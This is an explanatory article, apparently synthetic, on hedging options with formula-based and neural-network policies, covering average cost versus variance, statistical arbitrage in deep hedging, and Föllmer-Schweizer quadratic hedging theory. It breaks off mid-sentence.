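# Testing a learned hedging policy outside its training model: average cost, variance and Bartlett's delta

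## Hedging an option, and how a policy learns to do it

An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right, but not the duty, to trade an asset at a fixed price on a fixed date. Banks and trading firms sell options to customers, and each sale leaves the seller with a debt that depends on the asset's final price. Hedging means trading the asset so that gains on those trades offset increases in the debt. For half a century traders have used formulas to decide how much to trade, above all the one that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. Since the late 2010s researchers have also trained neural networks to make this decision, mostly on simulated prices. Both are hedging policies, meaning rules that turn the state of the market into a position in the asset.

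### One option and its hedge account

Suppose a trader sells one call option on a stock that trades at 100. The option gives its buyer the right to buy one share at 100, the strike price, in 30 days. The stock's volatility (the standard deviation of its returns, scaled to a year) is 20%, and the interest rate is zero. If the share trades at 105 on the last day, the buyer pays 100 for a share worth 105, which costs the seller 5. If it trades at 97, the buyer lets the option lapse and the seller owes nothing. The seller collects an option price, or premium, of about 2.29 on the first day in exchange for this one-sided risk.

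The premium goes into a hedge account, which holds shares and cash. The account is self-financing: no money enters or leaves it afterwards, so the trader pays for extra shares out of its cash and borrows when the cash runs out. The number of shares held against the option is the hedge ratio, and changing it is rebalancing, which this trader does once a day. Write S for the stock price, H for the hedge ratio and Y for the value of the account. From one day to the next, as Hientzsch (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Deep Stochastic Optimal Control for Final Quadratic Hedging*, sets it out, the account then follows

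Yᵢ₊₁ = Yᵢ + Hᵢ (Sᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ) − trading cost,

when the interest rate is zero. After 30 days the trader subtracts the account from what the buyer is owed:

hedging error = option payoff − final value of the hedge account.

A positive error is a loss to the seller. If the payoff is 5 and the account holds 4.80, the error is +0.20. A trader who had left the 2.29 in cash would have an error of +2.71 on the same path. Many papers instead report a hedging cost, which is the total cost of hedging over the option's life, including trading costs, and is often given as a percentage of the option price.

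The usual hedge ratio is delta, the rate at which the option's value changes with the stock price. For this option delta starts at 0.511, so the trader, who has sold the option, buys 0.511 of a share for about 51.14, borrowing 48.85. Suppose the stock closes at 101 the next day. The option is now worth 2.795, up by 0.508, and the shares have gained 0.511, so the trader is slightly ahead. Delta has risen to 0.581, and the trader buys another 0.07 of a share. If the stock had risen to 103, the option would have gained 1.80 and the shares only 1.53, leaving the trader with a loss of 0.27. If it had stayed at 100, the option would have lost 0.04 because a day had passed, and the trader would have gained that amount. Delta hedging once a day earns a little when the stock moves little and loses more when it moves a lot, because delta changes between trades.

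### Two models of the stock price

These figures come from the Black-Scholes model, in which the price moves in random proportional steps of constant typical size:

dS_t = μ S_t dt + σ S_t dW_t.

Here dS_t is the change in price over a short time dt, μ is the average growth rate, σ is the volatility, and dW_t is a random shock from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt. At zero interest, a call with strike K and τ years to run is worth

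C = S Φ(d₁) − K Φ(d₂), with d₁ = ln(S/K)/(σ√τ) + σ√τ/2 and d₂ = d₁ − σ√τ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. Delta is Φ(d₁). Setting S = K = 100, σ = 0.2 and τ = 30/365 gives the 2.29 and the 0.511. The growth rate μ does not appear in the formula, because a hedged seller has no stake in whether the stock drifts up or down.

The model's central result is that a trader who rebalances continuously and pays nothing to trade ends with exactly the payoff on every path, whether the stock finishes at 60 or at 140. *Bartlett's Delta revisited* (Keller-Ressel, 2022) describes delta hedging as the unique strategy that removes all risk in the model. Shortfalls like the 0.27 above come from trading only once a day, and their spread shrinks as the trader rebalances more often.

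Volatility is the only input to the price formula that traders cannot observe directly, so they infer it from the option's market price. The option's implied volatility is the value of σ at which the formula gives that price. There is only one such value, because the formula's price rises with σ. If the example option traded at 2.52 instead of 2.29, its implied volatility would be 22%. The practitioner delta is delta computed with the current implied volatility, and it lets traders keep using the formula in markets that do not satisfy its assumption.

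And markets do not obey it. Hagan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Managing Smile Risk*, start from the fact that options on the same asset with different strikes need different implied volatilities, which a single constant σ cannot supply. The most popular repair at the time made volatility a fixed function of price and date. They showed that it predicted the wrong direction of movement for the whole curve of implied volatilities when the asset's price moved, and so gave hedges that often did worse than the plain Black-Scholes ones. Their replacement, the SABR model (for "stochastic alpha, beta, rho", after its parameters), gives volatility a random motion of its own. In the lognormal form, where the parameter beta equals 1, it reads

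dS_t = μ S_t dt + σ_t S_t dW_t,

dσ_t = v σ_t dZ_t,

where the two shocks dW_t and dZ_t have correlation ρ. The volatility σ_t now carries a time subscript because it changes. The volatility of volatility, v, sets how fast: with v = 0.6, a volatility that starts at 20% ends the 30 days between roughly 17% and 23% on about two paths in three. A negative ρ means that volatility tends to rise when the price falls, the typical pattern in stock markets. With v = 0 the model collapses back into Black-Scholes. Some papers, among them those of Keller-Ressel and Hientzsch, write the volatility of volatility as η/2. Their η is twice v, and anyone who copies an η into the place of v simulates a market twice as restless as the one intended.

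In SABR the stock alone cannot hedge a call perfectly. To see why, split the volatility shock into a part that moves with the stock and a part that does not:

dZ_t = ρ dW_t + √(1 − ρ²) dB_t,

with dB_t independent of dW_t. The random part of a stock position's gain comes from dW_t alone. The option's value depends on σ_t as well as on the price, so it also responds to dB_t, and no number of shares contains any dB_t with which to cancel that. If implied volatility goes from 20% to 22% on the first day while the stock stays at 100, the option gains about 0.23, a tenth of the premium, and every possible holding of stock gains nothing. A market in which the available instruments cannot reproduce every payoff is incomplete. Only when ρ is exactly 1 or −1 does dB_t drop out and the stock suffice.

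Whether a market is incomplete depends on what the trader can trade, so Keller-Ressel can call SABR incomplete while Hagan and colleagues reject that description of stochastic-volatility models, since traders routinely hedge volatility risk by buying and selling other options. In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018) simulate a stock under the Heston model, which also has random volatility, and likewise let the hedger trade a second instrument, a variance swap (a contract that pays according to how much the price has fluctuated). With both instruments and continuous trading, a perfect hedge exists. For a trader who can trade only the stock, though, SABR is incomplete, and some spread in the hedging error will remain however good the policy is.

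### What a learned policy is

The policies in Hientzsch's work and in *Deep Hedging of Derivatives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) take in the time, the stock price and the current holding, and output the holding to keep until the next rebalancing. Black-Scholes delta hedging is also such a policy, but it ignores the current holding. The current holding matters when trading costs money, because moving from 0.50 to 0.51 of a share may cost more than the reduction in risk is worth. A learned policy replaces the Black-Scholes formula with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and training searches for good weights. Buehler and colleagues use a separate small network for each of 30 daily trading dates.

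The inputs do not include volatility. This is harmless on Black-Scholes paths, where volatility is constant and a policy trained at 20% learns to hedge for that figure. The omission matters on SABR paths because volatility changes. With ten days left and the stock at 103, the practitioner delta is 0.89 at an implied volatility of 15% and 0.73 at 30%, but a policy with only these three inputs and the same current holding gives the same output for both.

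The training data are simulated price paths. For Black-Scholes, the simulator multiplies each day's price by exp((μ − σ²/2)Δt + σ√Δt ε) to get the next day's price, where Δt is one day and ε is a new draw from the standard normal distribution. For SABR, it also updates σ_t each day, using a second random draw that has correlation ρ with the first. The simulator can generate as many paths as needed; Neagu, Godin and Kosseim (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Option Hedging*, trained on about 524,000. Training for the final hedging error requires the stock prices and the payoff at the end, but no option prices in between. This is useful for contracts that have no quoted price, but it also means that the policy learns how prices behave only from the simulator.

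### Two ways to train it

One way to train the policy is gradient descent through whole simulated paths, the method of Buehler and colleagues. The computer draws a batch of paths and runs the current policy along each from the first day to the last, updating the hedge account as it goes. It then combines the hedging errors, one per path, into a single score. Buehler and colleagues use risk measures such as expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst cases, while Hientzsch uses the mean-square hedging error, the average of the squared errors. Every operation between the weights and the score has a known derivative almost everywhere, so the chain rule gives the effect of each weight on the score through all 30 decisions. The computer shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the score, draws new paths and repeats, many thousands of times. This method is known as deep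 hedging, but Neagu and colleagues call it Monte Carlo policy gradient and Hientzsch calls it deep trajectory-based stochastic optimal control.

The other way, actor-critic reinforcement learning, learns from single days. It uses one network as the policy (the actor) and at least one more (the critic) to estimate the future results of holding a given number of shares in a given state. Hientzsch first splits the final result into daily rewards. Each day's reward is the gain on the shares less trading costs, with the payoff also subtracted on the last day. Because the quantity to be minimized is a square, the method needs two critics. If r is today's reward and G the sum of all later ones, then (r + G)² = r² + 2rG + G², so estimating the expected square also requires an estimate of the expected sum. One critic, Q, learns the expected sum and the other, K, learns the expected square. Each is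 trained by comparing its estimate for today with a target computed from today's reward and the critics' estimates for tomorrow. The actor's weights are then adjusted to favor holdings with a lower K. During training the algorithm adds random noise to the holdings, so that the critics also receive data on positions the actor would not have chosen. The actor is trained only on the critics' estimate of the hedging error, not the true error, so mistakes in that estimate affect the policy.

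Neagu and colleagues compared eight algorithms for hedging a one-year call with monthly rebalancing, in a simulated market with changing volatility. They scored each algorithm by averaging the squares of its losses and ignoring gains. Gradient descent through whole paths was the only algorithm to beat the Black-Scholes delta hedge within their computing budget. Their set-up gave a reward only at the end of each path, which makes learning harder for methods that learn day by day, so the result may not fully apply to daily rewards like those Hientzsch used.

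Some researchers say deep hedging is not reinforcement learning, because feedback arrives only at the end of a path. They also object that the method has no value function (the estimate a critic makes), no Bellman equation linking one day's estimate to the next, and no deliberate exploration. In *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?*, Godin (2026) replies that reinforcement learning is defined by the problem of learning to act through interaction, not by any one algorithm, and that deep hedging belongs to a long-established family of reinforcement learning methods called Monte Carlo policy gradients.

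Under either method, the weights reflect the training model, which is the price process that generated the paths. An in-model test runs the finished policy on fresh paths from that same process. A transfer test runs it on a different deployment model or on the real market. The transfer test matters to anyone who means to trade with the policy, since no simulator matches the market exactly. Hientzsch trained policies on Black-Scholes paths and ran them on SABR paths. They matched the average cost of a benchmark hedge, Bartlett's delta (a practitioner delta corrected for how volatility moves with price), but with a much wider spread of outcomes. The average and the spread thus support different verdicts on the same policy, which leaves open how to judge whether a policy still hedges in a market it wasn't trained on.

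## Why average cost barely separates a good hedge from a bad one

When the stock price has no drift and trading is free, every hedge has the same average cost, and so does not hedging at all. This holds in any model of the price, and the proof takes one line. Average cost is still the obvious first score for a hedging policy, because it is what a seller of many options pays per option in the long run.

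### One line of proof

With free trading and zero interest, the hedge account ends at its starting value Y₀ plus the sum of the daily gains Hᵢ(Sᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ). No drift means that on any day i, given the information available by then, the expected price change to the next day is zero. A price with this property is a martingale. The trader chooses the hedge ratio Hᵢ from the information available on day i, so from that day's point of view it is a fixed number and can come outside the expectation. Writing Eᵢ for the expectation given that information,

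E[Hᵢ(Sᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ)] = E[Hᵢ · Eᵢ(Sᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ)] = E[Hᵢ · 0] = 0.

Each day's gain averages zero, so their sum does too, and

E[hedging error] = E[option payoff] − Y₀.

The average hedging cost, where cost is the payoff minus the trading gains, does not depend on the hedge ratio. It equals the expected payoff, which is 2.29 for the 30-day call with Black-Scholes volatility of 20%. The average is the same whether a trader follows delta, holds a full share throughout, chooses the hedge by coin toss each morning, or buys nothing.

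Besides free trading and no drift, the argument requires the strategy to be square-integrable, meaning that its gains have finite variance. This guarantees that the expectations exist and, in continuous time, excludes schemes that double the bet after every loss without limit. The trader's orders must also not affect the price. Hientzsch assumes this, and Godin notes that deep hedging on historical data makes the same assumption.

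The same result appears in bank risk management. *Applying hedging strategies to estimate model risk and provision calculation* (Elices and Giménez, 2011) simulates the hedging of currency options in a market that follows the Heston model, while valuing the options with simpler models. The average profit or loss came from the gap between the market price and the model's price. Even random hedge ratios would not change this average, only the uncertainty around it. The paper measures model risk by the expected shortfall of the hedging result, which does depend on the hedge.

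### What a drift adds

Real stocks tend to drift upward, and then the hedge ratio does affect the average. Suppose a trader always holds δ more shares than delta. The extra holding earns δ times the total price change, which shifts the average and adds to the spread by roughly

shift in average = δSμT, added standard deviation = δSσ√T,

where T is the option's life in years. With δ = 0.1, μ = 5% and the 30-day call, the shift is 0.04 and the added standard deviation is 0.57, on an option worth 2.29. (These figures, and the others for the 30-day call below, are fresh arithmetic from the formulas and do not come from a published test.)

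The standard deviation is σ/(μ√T) times the average, or about 14 times, whatever the size of δ. The average grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows in proportion to the square root of time, so the average is least informative for short options. On real data, a tester would need about 780 separate 30-day periods, or 64 years, for the average of 0.04 to be two standard errors above zero. A simulator can generate that many paths in moments, but the effect is still less than 2% of the premium.

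Daily delta hedging already has a standard deviation of about 0.36, because the trader rebalances only once a day. Overhedging adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.57. The variances add, so the overhedged position has a standard deviation of √(0.36² + 0.57²), or about 0.7. The table compares this with two other bad hedges. The standard deviations are for a price without drift, and a 5% drift changes them little.

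| Hedge of the 30-day call | Average cost, no drift | Average cost, 5% drift | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, rebalanced daily | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.4 |
| Delta plus 0.1 | 2.29 | 2.25 | 0.7 |
| Delta plus or minus 0.1, by a daily coin toss | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.7 |
| No hedge | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.5 |

Not hedging at all raises the average cost by only about 0.2, but it raises the standard deviation to one and a half times the premium. When the stock drifts upward, the overhedged position has the lowest average cost of the four, below that of the correct hedge.

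### Errors that average to zero

The coin-toss row is probably closer to the errors a neural network makes. The network's hedge ratio is a little high in some states and a little low in others, with no consistent direction. If each day's error has mean zero and is independent of the next price move, its expected gain is zero, with or without drift, so the average cost does not change.

Unlike the average cost, the variance does separate a good hedge from a bad one. A hedging error of 0.1 share, random in sign each day, times a typical daily price move of about 1.05, gives a gain or loss of about 0.10 per day. Over 30 days these accumulate to √30 × 0.105 = 0.57, the same figure as for the constant error. The two figures match because a constant error also meets a new random price move each day, and the added variance depends on the squared errors in the hedge ratio, so their signs don't matter.

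The mean-square hedging error equals the squared mean of the error plus its variance (lecture notes, *An Introduction to Financial Derivatives*, 2026), so it penalizes a systematic shortfall or surplus as well as the spread. For the constant error of 0.1 at 5% drift, the squared mean is 0.0017 and the added variance is 0.33.

### Why matching the initial volatility makes the averages agree

Hientzsch tested Black-Scholes-trained policies and the benchmark, Bartlett's delta, on the same SABR price process. If that process has no drift and trading is free, all the policies must have the same average cost, the expected payoff under SABR, regardless of the volatility used in training. Even a network trained at 60% volatility would match Bartlett's delta on average cost.

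The initial volatility matters through the starting cash. A seller who relies on the training model also takes the option price from it and puts that amount into the hedge account. The average hedging error in deployment is then the difference between the two models' option prices. Hientzsch shows that the starting cash only shifts the final result by an additive amount, so one can choose the best amount separately for each strategy or let training find it.

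Hientzsch trained the policies at the volatility with which the SABR paths start, 20%. This nearly eliminates the difference. For an option whose strike equals the current price, the formula that Hagan and colleagues derived for implied volatility in the lognormal SABR model reduces to

implied volatility ≈ σ₀ [1 + (ρvσ₀/4 + (2 − 3ρ²)v²/24) T].

With Hientzsch's parameters, σ₀ = 0.2, v = 0.475 and ρ = 0.5, the bracket is 1.0019 at 30 days, and the implied volatility is about 20.04%. The SABR price is then 2.292, about 0.2% above the Black-Scholes price of 2.287. Hientzsch's version of the formula leaves out the term in T and gives an implied volatility of exactly 20%.

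The prices are so close because the value of an at-the-money option is almost proportional to volatility, so paths on which volatility rises add about as much to the expected payoff as paths on which it falls take away. The gap grows with the option's life, and at one year the same parameters give a volatility of about 20.5% and prices that differ by more than 2%. But for a 30-day option, two models' prices can be within 0.005 of each other even though one model includes a risk that the other omits.

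Hientzsch lists a 5% drift among the default parameters, so the averages need not agree exactly. By the calculation above, a hedge ratio that was wrong by 0.1 throughout would change the average by 0.04, which is hard to see on a histogram. It was therefore nearly guaranteed before training that the policies would match Bartlett's delta on average.

### When the average does carry information

Trading costs make the average differ between hedges, because each trade lowers the account. At Hientzsch's rate of 0.1% of the value traded, daily delta hedging of the 30-day call costs about 0.2, roughly a tenth of the premium. A quarter of that goes on the first purchase of shares and the rest on rebalancing. A policy that trades less can save a meaningful part of this. *Deep Hedging of Derivatives Using Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a trader who sold a one-year call on 10,000 shares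 and, six months later, needs 8,700 shares to be delta hedged. A trader who holds 6,000 should probably buy only part of the difference, and end up further below 8,700 than one who already holds 8,000.

Even with trading costs, average cost alone is not enough to choose a hedging policy. A seller who never hedges pays no trading costs and, if the asset price has no drift, has the lowest average cost. The objective in that paper is therefore the average cost plus a constant times the standard deviation of the cost. The constant sets how much extra average cost the trader will accept for a given reduction in risk. Comparing averages means little when the policies have very different standard deviations.

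A wrong starting price also affects the average hedging error. Suppose the training model has a volatility of 25% and the seller charges the model's price, 2.86, in a market where volatility starts at 20%. If the stock price has no drift, the average hedging error is −0.57, which is a profit. The profit comes from overcharging the customer and would be the same if the seller had never bought a share, so it gives a tester no information about the quality of the hedge.

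Some authors also use the average to judge whether a hedge is too large or too small. *Learning to Hedge Swaptions* (2025), a study of options on interest-rate swaps, treats a negative average error as systematic overhedging and a positive one as underhedging. This works for a stock that drifts upward, as the overhedged row in the table shows. If the stock drifts downward, the signs reverse, and if it has no drift, overhedging and underhedging both leave the average at zero.

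### Profit from the drift

The remaining reason average costs differ is that the policy exploits a drift in prices. In their later work on simulators fitted to market data, Buehler and colleagues also prove the converse of the argument above. Without trading costs, a market offers no strategy with a positive expected gain if and only if its prices are martingales. If the expected price change on some day is not zero, a trader can buy before an expected rise or sell before an expected fall, trade on that day's move alone, and expect a profit. Simulators fitted to a decade of rising share prices contain many such opportunities, and a policy trained on them will find some.

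Buehler and colleagues show that, under exponential utility (a score that weights losses more heavily as they grow) and with no transaction costs, the trained strategy is the sum of a true hedge and a bet. The bet is the strategy the network would follow if it had nothing to hedge, so it does not depend on the option.

To remove the drift, they first train a network with nothing to hedge, which finds the best pure bet in the simulator. They then give less weight to the simulated paths on which that bet did well, so that no strategy has an expected gain larger than its trading costs, and train the hedge on the reweighted paths. In one experiment they used the stock and two ordinary options to hedge a digital call, which pays a fixed amount if the price ends above the strike. The hedge trained with the drift had wider tails. When they shifted the market slightly, its results became much worse,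 while those of the drift-free hedge hardly changed. They chose shifts that hurt a strategy relying on the drift, so the experiment shows robustness to a wrong drift but does not test what happens when volatility behaves differently.

### The statistical-arbitrage debate

If a trained hedge is a true hedge plus a bet, some of deep hedging's reported advantage over delta hedging may come from the bet. In *Relationship between deep hedging and delta hedging*, Horikawa and Nakagawa (2024) prove that the deep hedge equals the delta hedge plus the best statistical arbitrage, assuming zero interest, no trading costs and a payoff that delta hedging replicates exactly. They call a strategy a statistical arbitrage when its trading gains alone, starting from nothing, have a risk of zero or less under the chosen risk measure.

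Under exact replication, the payoff equals the option price plus the gains from holding delta. Substituting this into the final result of any other strategy cancels the option and leaves a constant plus the gains from the difference between the two holdings. Minimizing the risk of that result is therefore the same as choosing the best bet on the stock, and the choice doesn't depend on the option.

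In their example, the bet on the drift is large. With a stock price of 1, a drift of 5%, a volatility of 20% and the entropic risk measure (the counterpart of exponential utility) at a risk aversion of 1, the trained policy beat delta on average but had a large tail risk. The standard formula for such an investor gives a bet of μ/σ² = 1.25 in stock, while the hedge needs about half a share. The number of shares in the bet also depends on the units. If the stock had traded at 100 with the same risk aversion, the bet would still have been 1.25 in money, but that is only one eightieth of a share, which would have been too small to notice.

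When Horikawa and Nakagawa used expected shortfall over the worst half of outcomes as the risk measure, the gap between the deep hedge and delta stayed near zero as they raised the drift from 0 to 20%. They suggest that this measure may justify ignoring the drift altogether. For normally distributed gains, holding extra stock improves the average of the worst half only if its expected gain exceeds about 0.8 standard deviations, and in the 30-day example the expected gain is a fourteenth of a standard deviation.

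That conclusion did not carry over to a market in which delta hedging cannot replicate the option. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) used a GARCH model fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. In this model, each day's volatility depends on the previous day's return. They sold a 63-day call worth 3.16 and trained eight policies to hedge it, each to minimize expected shortfall over a different share of the worst outcomes. They then tested the difference between each policy's position and the delta hedge as a separate trading strategy on 100,000 new simulated paths.

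The five policies trained on the worst half of outcomes, or on a larger share, earned about 1.37 more than delta hedging on average, which is over 40% of the option price. Their holdings had almost no relation to delta, with a rank correlation of −0.27. Their average gains differ by only 0.002, which suggests that they all bought as many shares as the borrowing limit allowed. The policy that minimized the average cost over the worst 99% of outcomes, which is practically the plain average cost, stopped hedging and bought stock.

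By contrast, the holdings of policies trained on the worst 15%, 10% or 5% of outcomes followed delta closely, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. These policies reduced expected shortfall by 0.12 to 0.13 compared with delta hedging, but earned 0.04 to 0.37 less on average. So in this experiment, the policies that hedged had worse averages than the ones that speculated.

François and colleagues conclude that a suitable risk measure prevents speculation. Whether a measure is suitable must depend on the drift, the volatility and the option's life, since these determine how attractive speculation looks. François and colleagues use a drift of 0.06% a day, or about 15% a year, which is three times Hientzsch's default.

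They also doubt that removing statistical arbitrage from the simulator, as Buehler and colleagues do, is enough. The worst-half policy's bet earned as much as the others, but its risk was slightly positive, at 0.07, so it was not formally a statistical arbitrage. This objection depends on the definition, however. Buehler and colleagues count any strategy with a positive expected gain as a statistical arbitrage, and no bet has a positive expected gain once prices are martingales.

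The same four researchers repeated the test in *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025), where the policies hedge with an at-the-money option with 84 days to expiry. Every difference strategy had a positive risk, and the researchers found no evidence of statistical arbitrage. The worst-half policy in the GARCH market also had a positive risk, so this test alone can't determine whether a policy is speculating.

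Market data make the question harder, because nobody knows the true drift. Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, trained policies on S&P 500 options with a daily objective that penalizes losses and gives almost no credit for gains. The policies hedged a long call by shorting the index, and they usually shorted less than the Black-Scholes delta. Zernikov's explanation is that implied volatility tends to rise when the index falls, so the call loses less than Black-Scholes predicts and needs a smaller hedge. But a smaller short position also earns more in a rising market, which could also explain the choice. The average profit is the same under either explanation, but the spread of profits can help to separate them. The smaller hedge reduced downside variance in most test years between 2015 and 2023, which favors Zernikov's account, though it raised ordinary variance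 in 2023, when the link between the index and volatility was unusually weak.

Hientzsch's policies minimize the mean-square hedging error, which rewards bets much less because it penalizes a surplus as much as a shortfall. A bet on the drift therefore probably doesn't explain the wide spread of those policies on SABR paths.

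## Defining the best possible hedge: the Föllmer-Schweizer theory

On SABR paths, a trader who holds only the stock cannot reduce the spread of hedging errors to zero. A policy with a wide spread may therefore be a poor hedge or close to the best one available, and it is hard to judge which without knowing how small the spread could have been. Quadratic hedging, a theory that Hans Föllmer, Dieter Sondermann and Martin Schweizer developed from the mid-1980s, gives the hedge with the smallest mean-square error and a formula for the error that remains. Its basic tool is linear regression.

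### One period

*Hedging by Sequential Regression* is based on a talk that Föllmer and Schweizer gave to Swiss actuaries in September 1987, a month before the stock market crashed. They open by arguing that there were mathematical reasons, besides the crash, to expect less of option hedging. Their first example has no risk. A hundred dollars cost 135 Swiss francs, and a bank sells the right to buy them later for 145. On the final date they will cost either 175 or 80, and the interest rate is 5%. The bank charges 18.6 francs for the option, borrows 24.1 and buys 31.6 dollars for 42.7. If the dollar rises, the bank's dollars are worth 55.3 francs, which covers the 30 it owes the customer and the 25.3 it owes on the loan. If the dollar falls, they are worth 25.3, which repays the loan. The bank breaks even in both cases, so the price and the hedge don't depend on the probability that the dollar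 rises.

Now suppose the dollar could also stay at 135. In that case the customer lets the option lapse, and the bank sells its dollars for 42.7, repays the loan and keeps a profit of 17.4. The hedge is no longer exact, and a bank that cuts its price to allow for this profit will make a loss in the other two cases. Föllmer and Schweizer point out that a third outcome makes it impossible to reduce the risk to zero, so they look for the position and starting amount that minimize the average squared error.

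This is the ordinary problem of fitting a straight line. Let C₁ be what the option is worth at the end of the period, ΔS the change in the stock price, H the hedge ratio and Y₀ the starting amount. With zero interest the error is C₁ − Y₀ − HΔS, and the best choices are

H = Cov(C₁, ΔS) / Var(ΔS) and Y₀ = E[C₁] − H·E[ΔS].

The hedge ratio is the slope of the line and the starting amount is its intercept. The smallest possible mean-square error is

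Var(C₁)·(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the option's value and the price change. Föllmer and Schweizer call this remainder the option's intrinsic risk.

A hypothetical stock priced at 100 will rise by 10 with probability 1/4, stay at 100 with probability 1/2, or fall by 10 with probability 1/4. A call with strike 100 pays 10, 0 or 0 in these cases. The covariance between the payoff and the price change is 25, and the variance of the price change is 50, so the best hedge ratio is 25/50 = 0.5. The expected payoff is 2.5, which is also the starting amount because the price has no drift.

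| Price change | Probability | Payoff | Final account | Hedging error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 1/4 | 10 | 7.5 | +2.5 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| −10 | 1/4 | 0 | −2.5 | +2.5 |

The seller loses 2.5 if the price moves in either direction and gains 2.5 if it doesn't move. The mean-square error is 6.25, compared with 18.75 for a seller who doesn't hedge. Trading the stock can't remove the remaining error, because the seller would need something that gains both when the stock rises and when it falls, and a stock holding gains in one case what it loses in the other. A second option on the same stock could remove it, because the seller would then have three instruments (cash, stock and option) for three outcomes.

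The remaining error is uncorrelated with the price change, as in any regression with an intercept, so a hedge ratio of H instead of 0.5 adds (H − 0.5)² × 50 to the mean-square error. Holding 0.6 of a share raises it from 6.25 to 6.75. Holding a whole share raises it to 18.75, the same as holding none.

### Many periods, working backwards

With several trading dates, the trader solves the last period first, then uses the resulting option values as the targets for the period before. Suppose the invented stock makes two such moves in a row and the strike is still 100.

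If the stock first rises to 110, it will end at 120, 110 or 100 and the call will pay 20, 10 or 0, always the stock price minus 100. Holding one share and owing 100 reproduces this payoff exactly, so the call is worth 10 and the remaining error is zero. If the stock falls to 90, the call will pay nothing. If the price is still 100, the trader faces the one-period problem above, with a hedge ratio of 0.5, an option value of 2.5 and a remaining error of 6.25.

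The targets for the first period are therefore 10, 2.5 and 0. Regressing them on the price change gives a hedge ratio of 0.5, a starting amount of 3.75 and errors of 1.25 in either direction, whose mean square is 1.56. The stock is at 100 after the first move half the time, so the total is 1.56 + ½ × 6.25 = 4.69. Without a hedge it would be 35.9. In general, writing the subscript k for what the trader knows on date k,

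Hₖ = Covₖ(Cₖ₊₁, ΔSₖ₊₁) / Varₖ(ΔSₖ₊₁) and Cₖ = Eₖ[Cₖ₊₁] − Hₖ·Eₖ[ΔSₖ₊₁],

starting from the payoff on the last date. When each step has only two outcomes, *Stability and asymptotic analysis of the Föllmer-Schweizer decomposition* (2020) shows that this recursion is equivalent to the textbook formula for hedging on a binomial tree.

Föllmer and Schweizer's trader differs from the trader with the self-financing account only in adding or withdrawing cash after each move so that the account equals the option's new value. If the stock stays at 100 after the first move, the account holds 3.75 against an option worth 2.5, and the trader takes out 1.25. If the stock rises to 110, the account holds 8.75 against an option worth 10, and the trader puts in 1.25. These adjustments average zero at every date, a property Föllmer and Schweizer call mean-self-financing.

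A self-financing trader with the same hedge ratios makes no adjustments, so the final hedging error is the sum of the adjustments skipped. On the path where the stock never moves, that sum is −1.25 − 2.5 = −3.75, a gain equal to the whole starting amount. Adjustments on different dates are uncorrelated, so the mean-square hedging error is the sum of their variances, which is again 4.69.

### Continuous time

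*Hedging of Non-Redundant Contingent Claims* (Föllmer and Sondermann, 1985) treats the case of a price without drift. A non-redundant claim is one that trading in the existing assets cannot reproduce. Average cost does not depend on the strategy when the price is a martingale, so Föllmer and Sondermann conclude that the hedger should minimize risk.

In continuous time the regression runs at every instant:

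H_t = d⟨S,C⟩_t / d⟨S,S⟩_t.

Here ⟨S,C⟩ is the covariation of the stock price and the option value, the running total of the products of their simultaneous small changes. ⟨S,S⟩ is the running total of the squared changes in the stock price. The formula comes from splitting the option value into a starting amount, the gains from hedging and a residual:

C_t = C₀ + ∫₀ᵗ H_u dS_u + L_t, with ⟨L,S⟩ = 0.

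Taking the covariation of both sides with S gives d⟨C,S⟩ = H d⟨S,S⟩ + d⟨L,S⟩. The last term is required to be zero, so H = d⟨C,S⟩/d⟨S,S⟩. The split is called the Galtchouk-Kunita-Watanabe decomposition. Keller-Ressel describes it as a regression of the whole path of the option value on the path of hedging gains, with C₀ as the intercept, H as the slope and L as the residual. The condition ⟨L,S⟩ = 0 means that the residual's changes are uncorrelated with the price changes at every instant, which is stronger than zero correlation at the end.

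This split also gives the cost of using any other hedge. If a trader starts with C₀ and follows some other strategy θ, the hedging error is the residual L_T plus the gains from the difference H − θ. The two parts are uncorrelated, so

MSHE(θ) = E[∫₀ᵀ (H_t − θ_t)² d⟨S,S⟩_t] + E[L_T²].

The trader controls only the first term, which is zero when θ = H. The second term is the intrinsic risk, which no strategy can avoid. Föllmer and Sondermann prove that the minimizing strategy is unique and that the intrinsic risk is zero exactly when trading can reproduce the option. If the hedge ratio for the 30-day call is always wrong by 0.1, the first term is about 0.1² × 20² × 30/365 = 0.33, which is the added variance found earlier for both random and constant errors.

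Under Black-Scholes, the option value depends only on the stock price and the date. Its random changes are therefore delta times the price changes, so H is delta and the residual L is zero. In SABR, L contains the option's response to the part of the volatility shock that is independent of the stock, and H is Bartlett's delta, up to the accuracy of the approximate SABR formula for implied volatility.

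### What a drift changes

The theory has two branches. Local risk-minimization lets the trader add and withdraw cash, and keeps these adjustments small at each step. Mean-variance hedging fixes the starting amount, allows no cash in or out, and minimizes the final squared error. The two methods give the same hedge only when there is no drift.

The two-step example shows how the two hedgers differ. If the probabilities of a rise, no move and a fall are changed to 0.35, 0.5 and 0.15, the stock gains 2 per step on average. This drift is far stronger than any real one, which makes the effect visible. Backward regression now gives a starting amount of 3.52 and a first hedge ratio of 0.56. The mean-variance hedger makes the same choices at the start, but the two hedge differently after the first move.

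| Stock price after first move | Option value | Self-financing account | Local hedge ratio | Mean-variance hedge ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 9.11 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 3.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 90 | 0 | −2.07 | 0 | 0.08 |

At 90 the option cannot pay anything, yet the mean-variance hedger holds 0.08 of a share. The account is 2.07 short, the stock tends to rise, and a small bet on it repairs part of the shortfall on average. At 100 the account is ahead, so the hedger holds less stock than the option alone would require. In each row,

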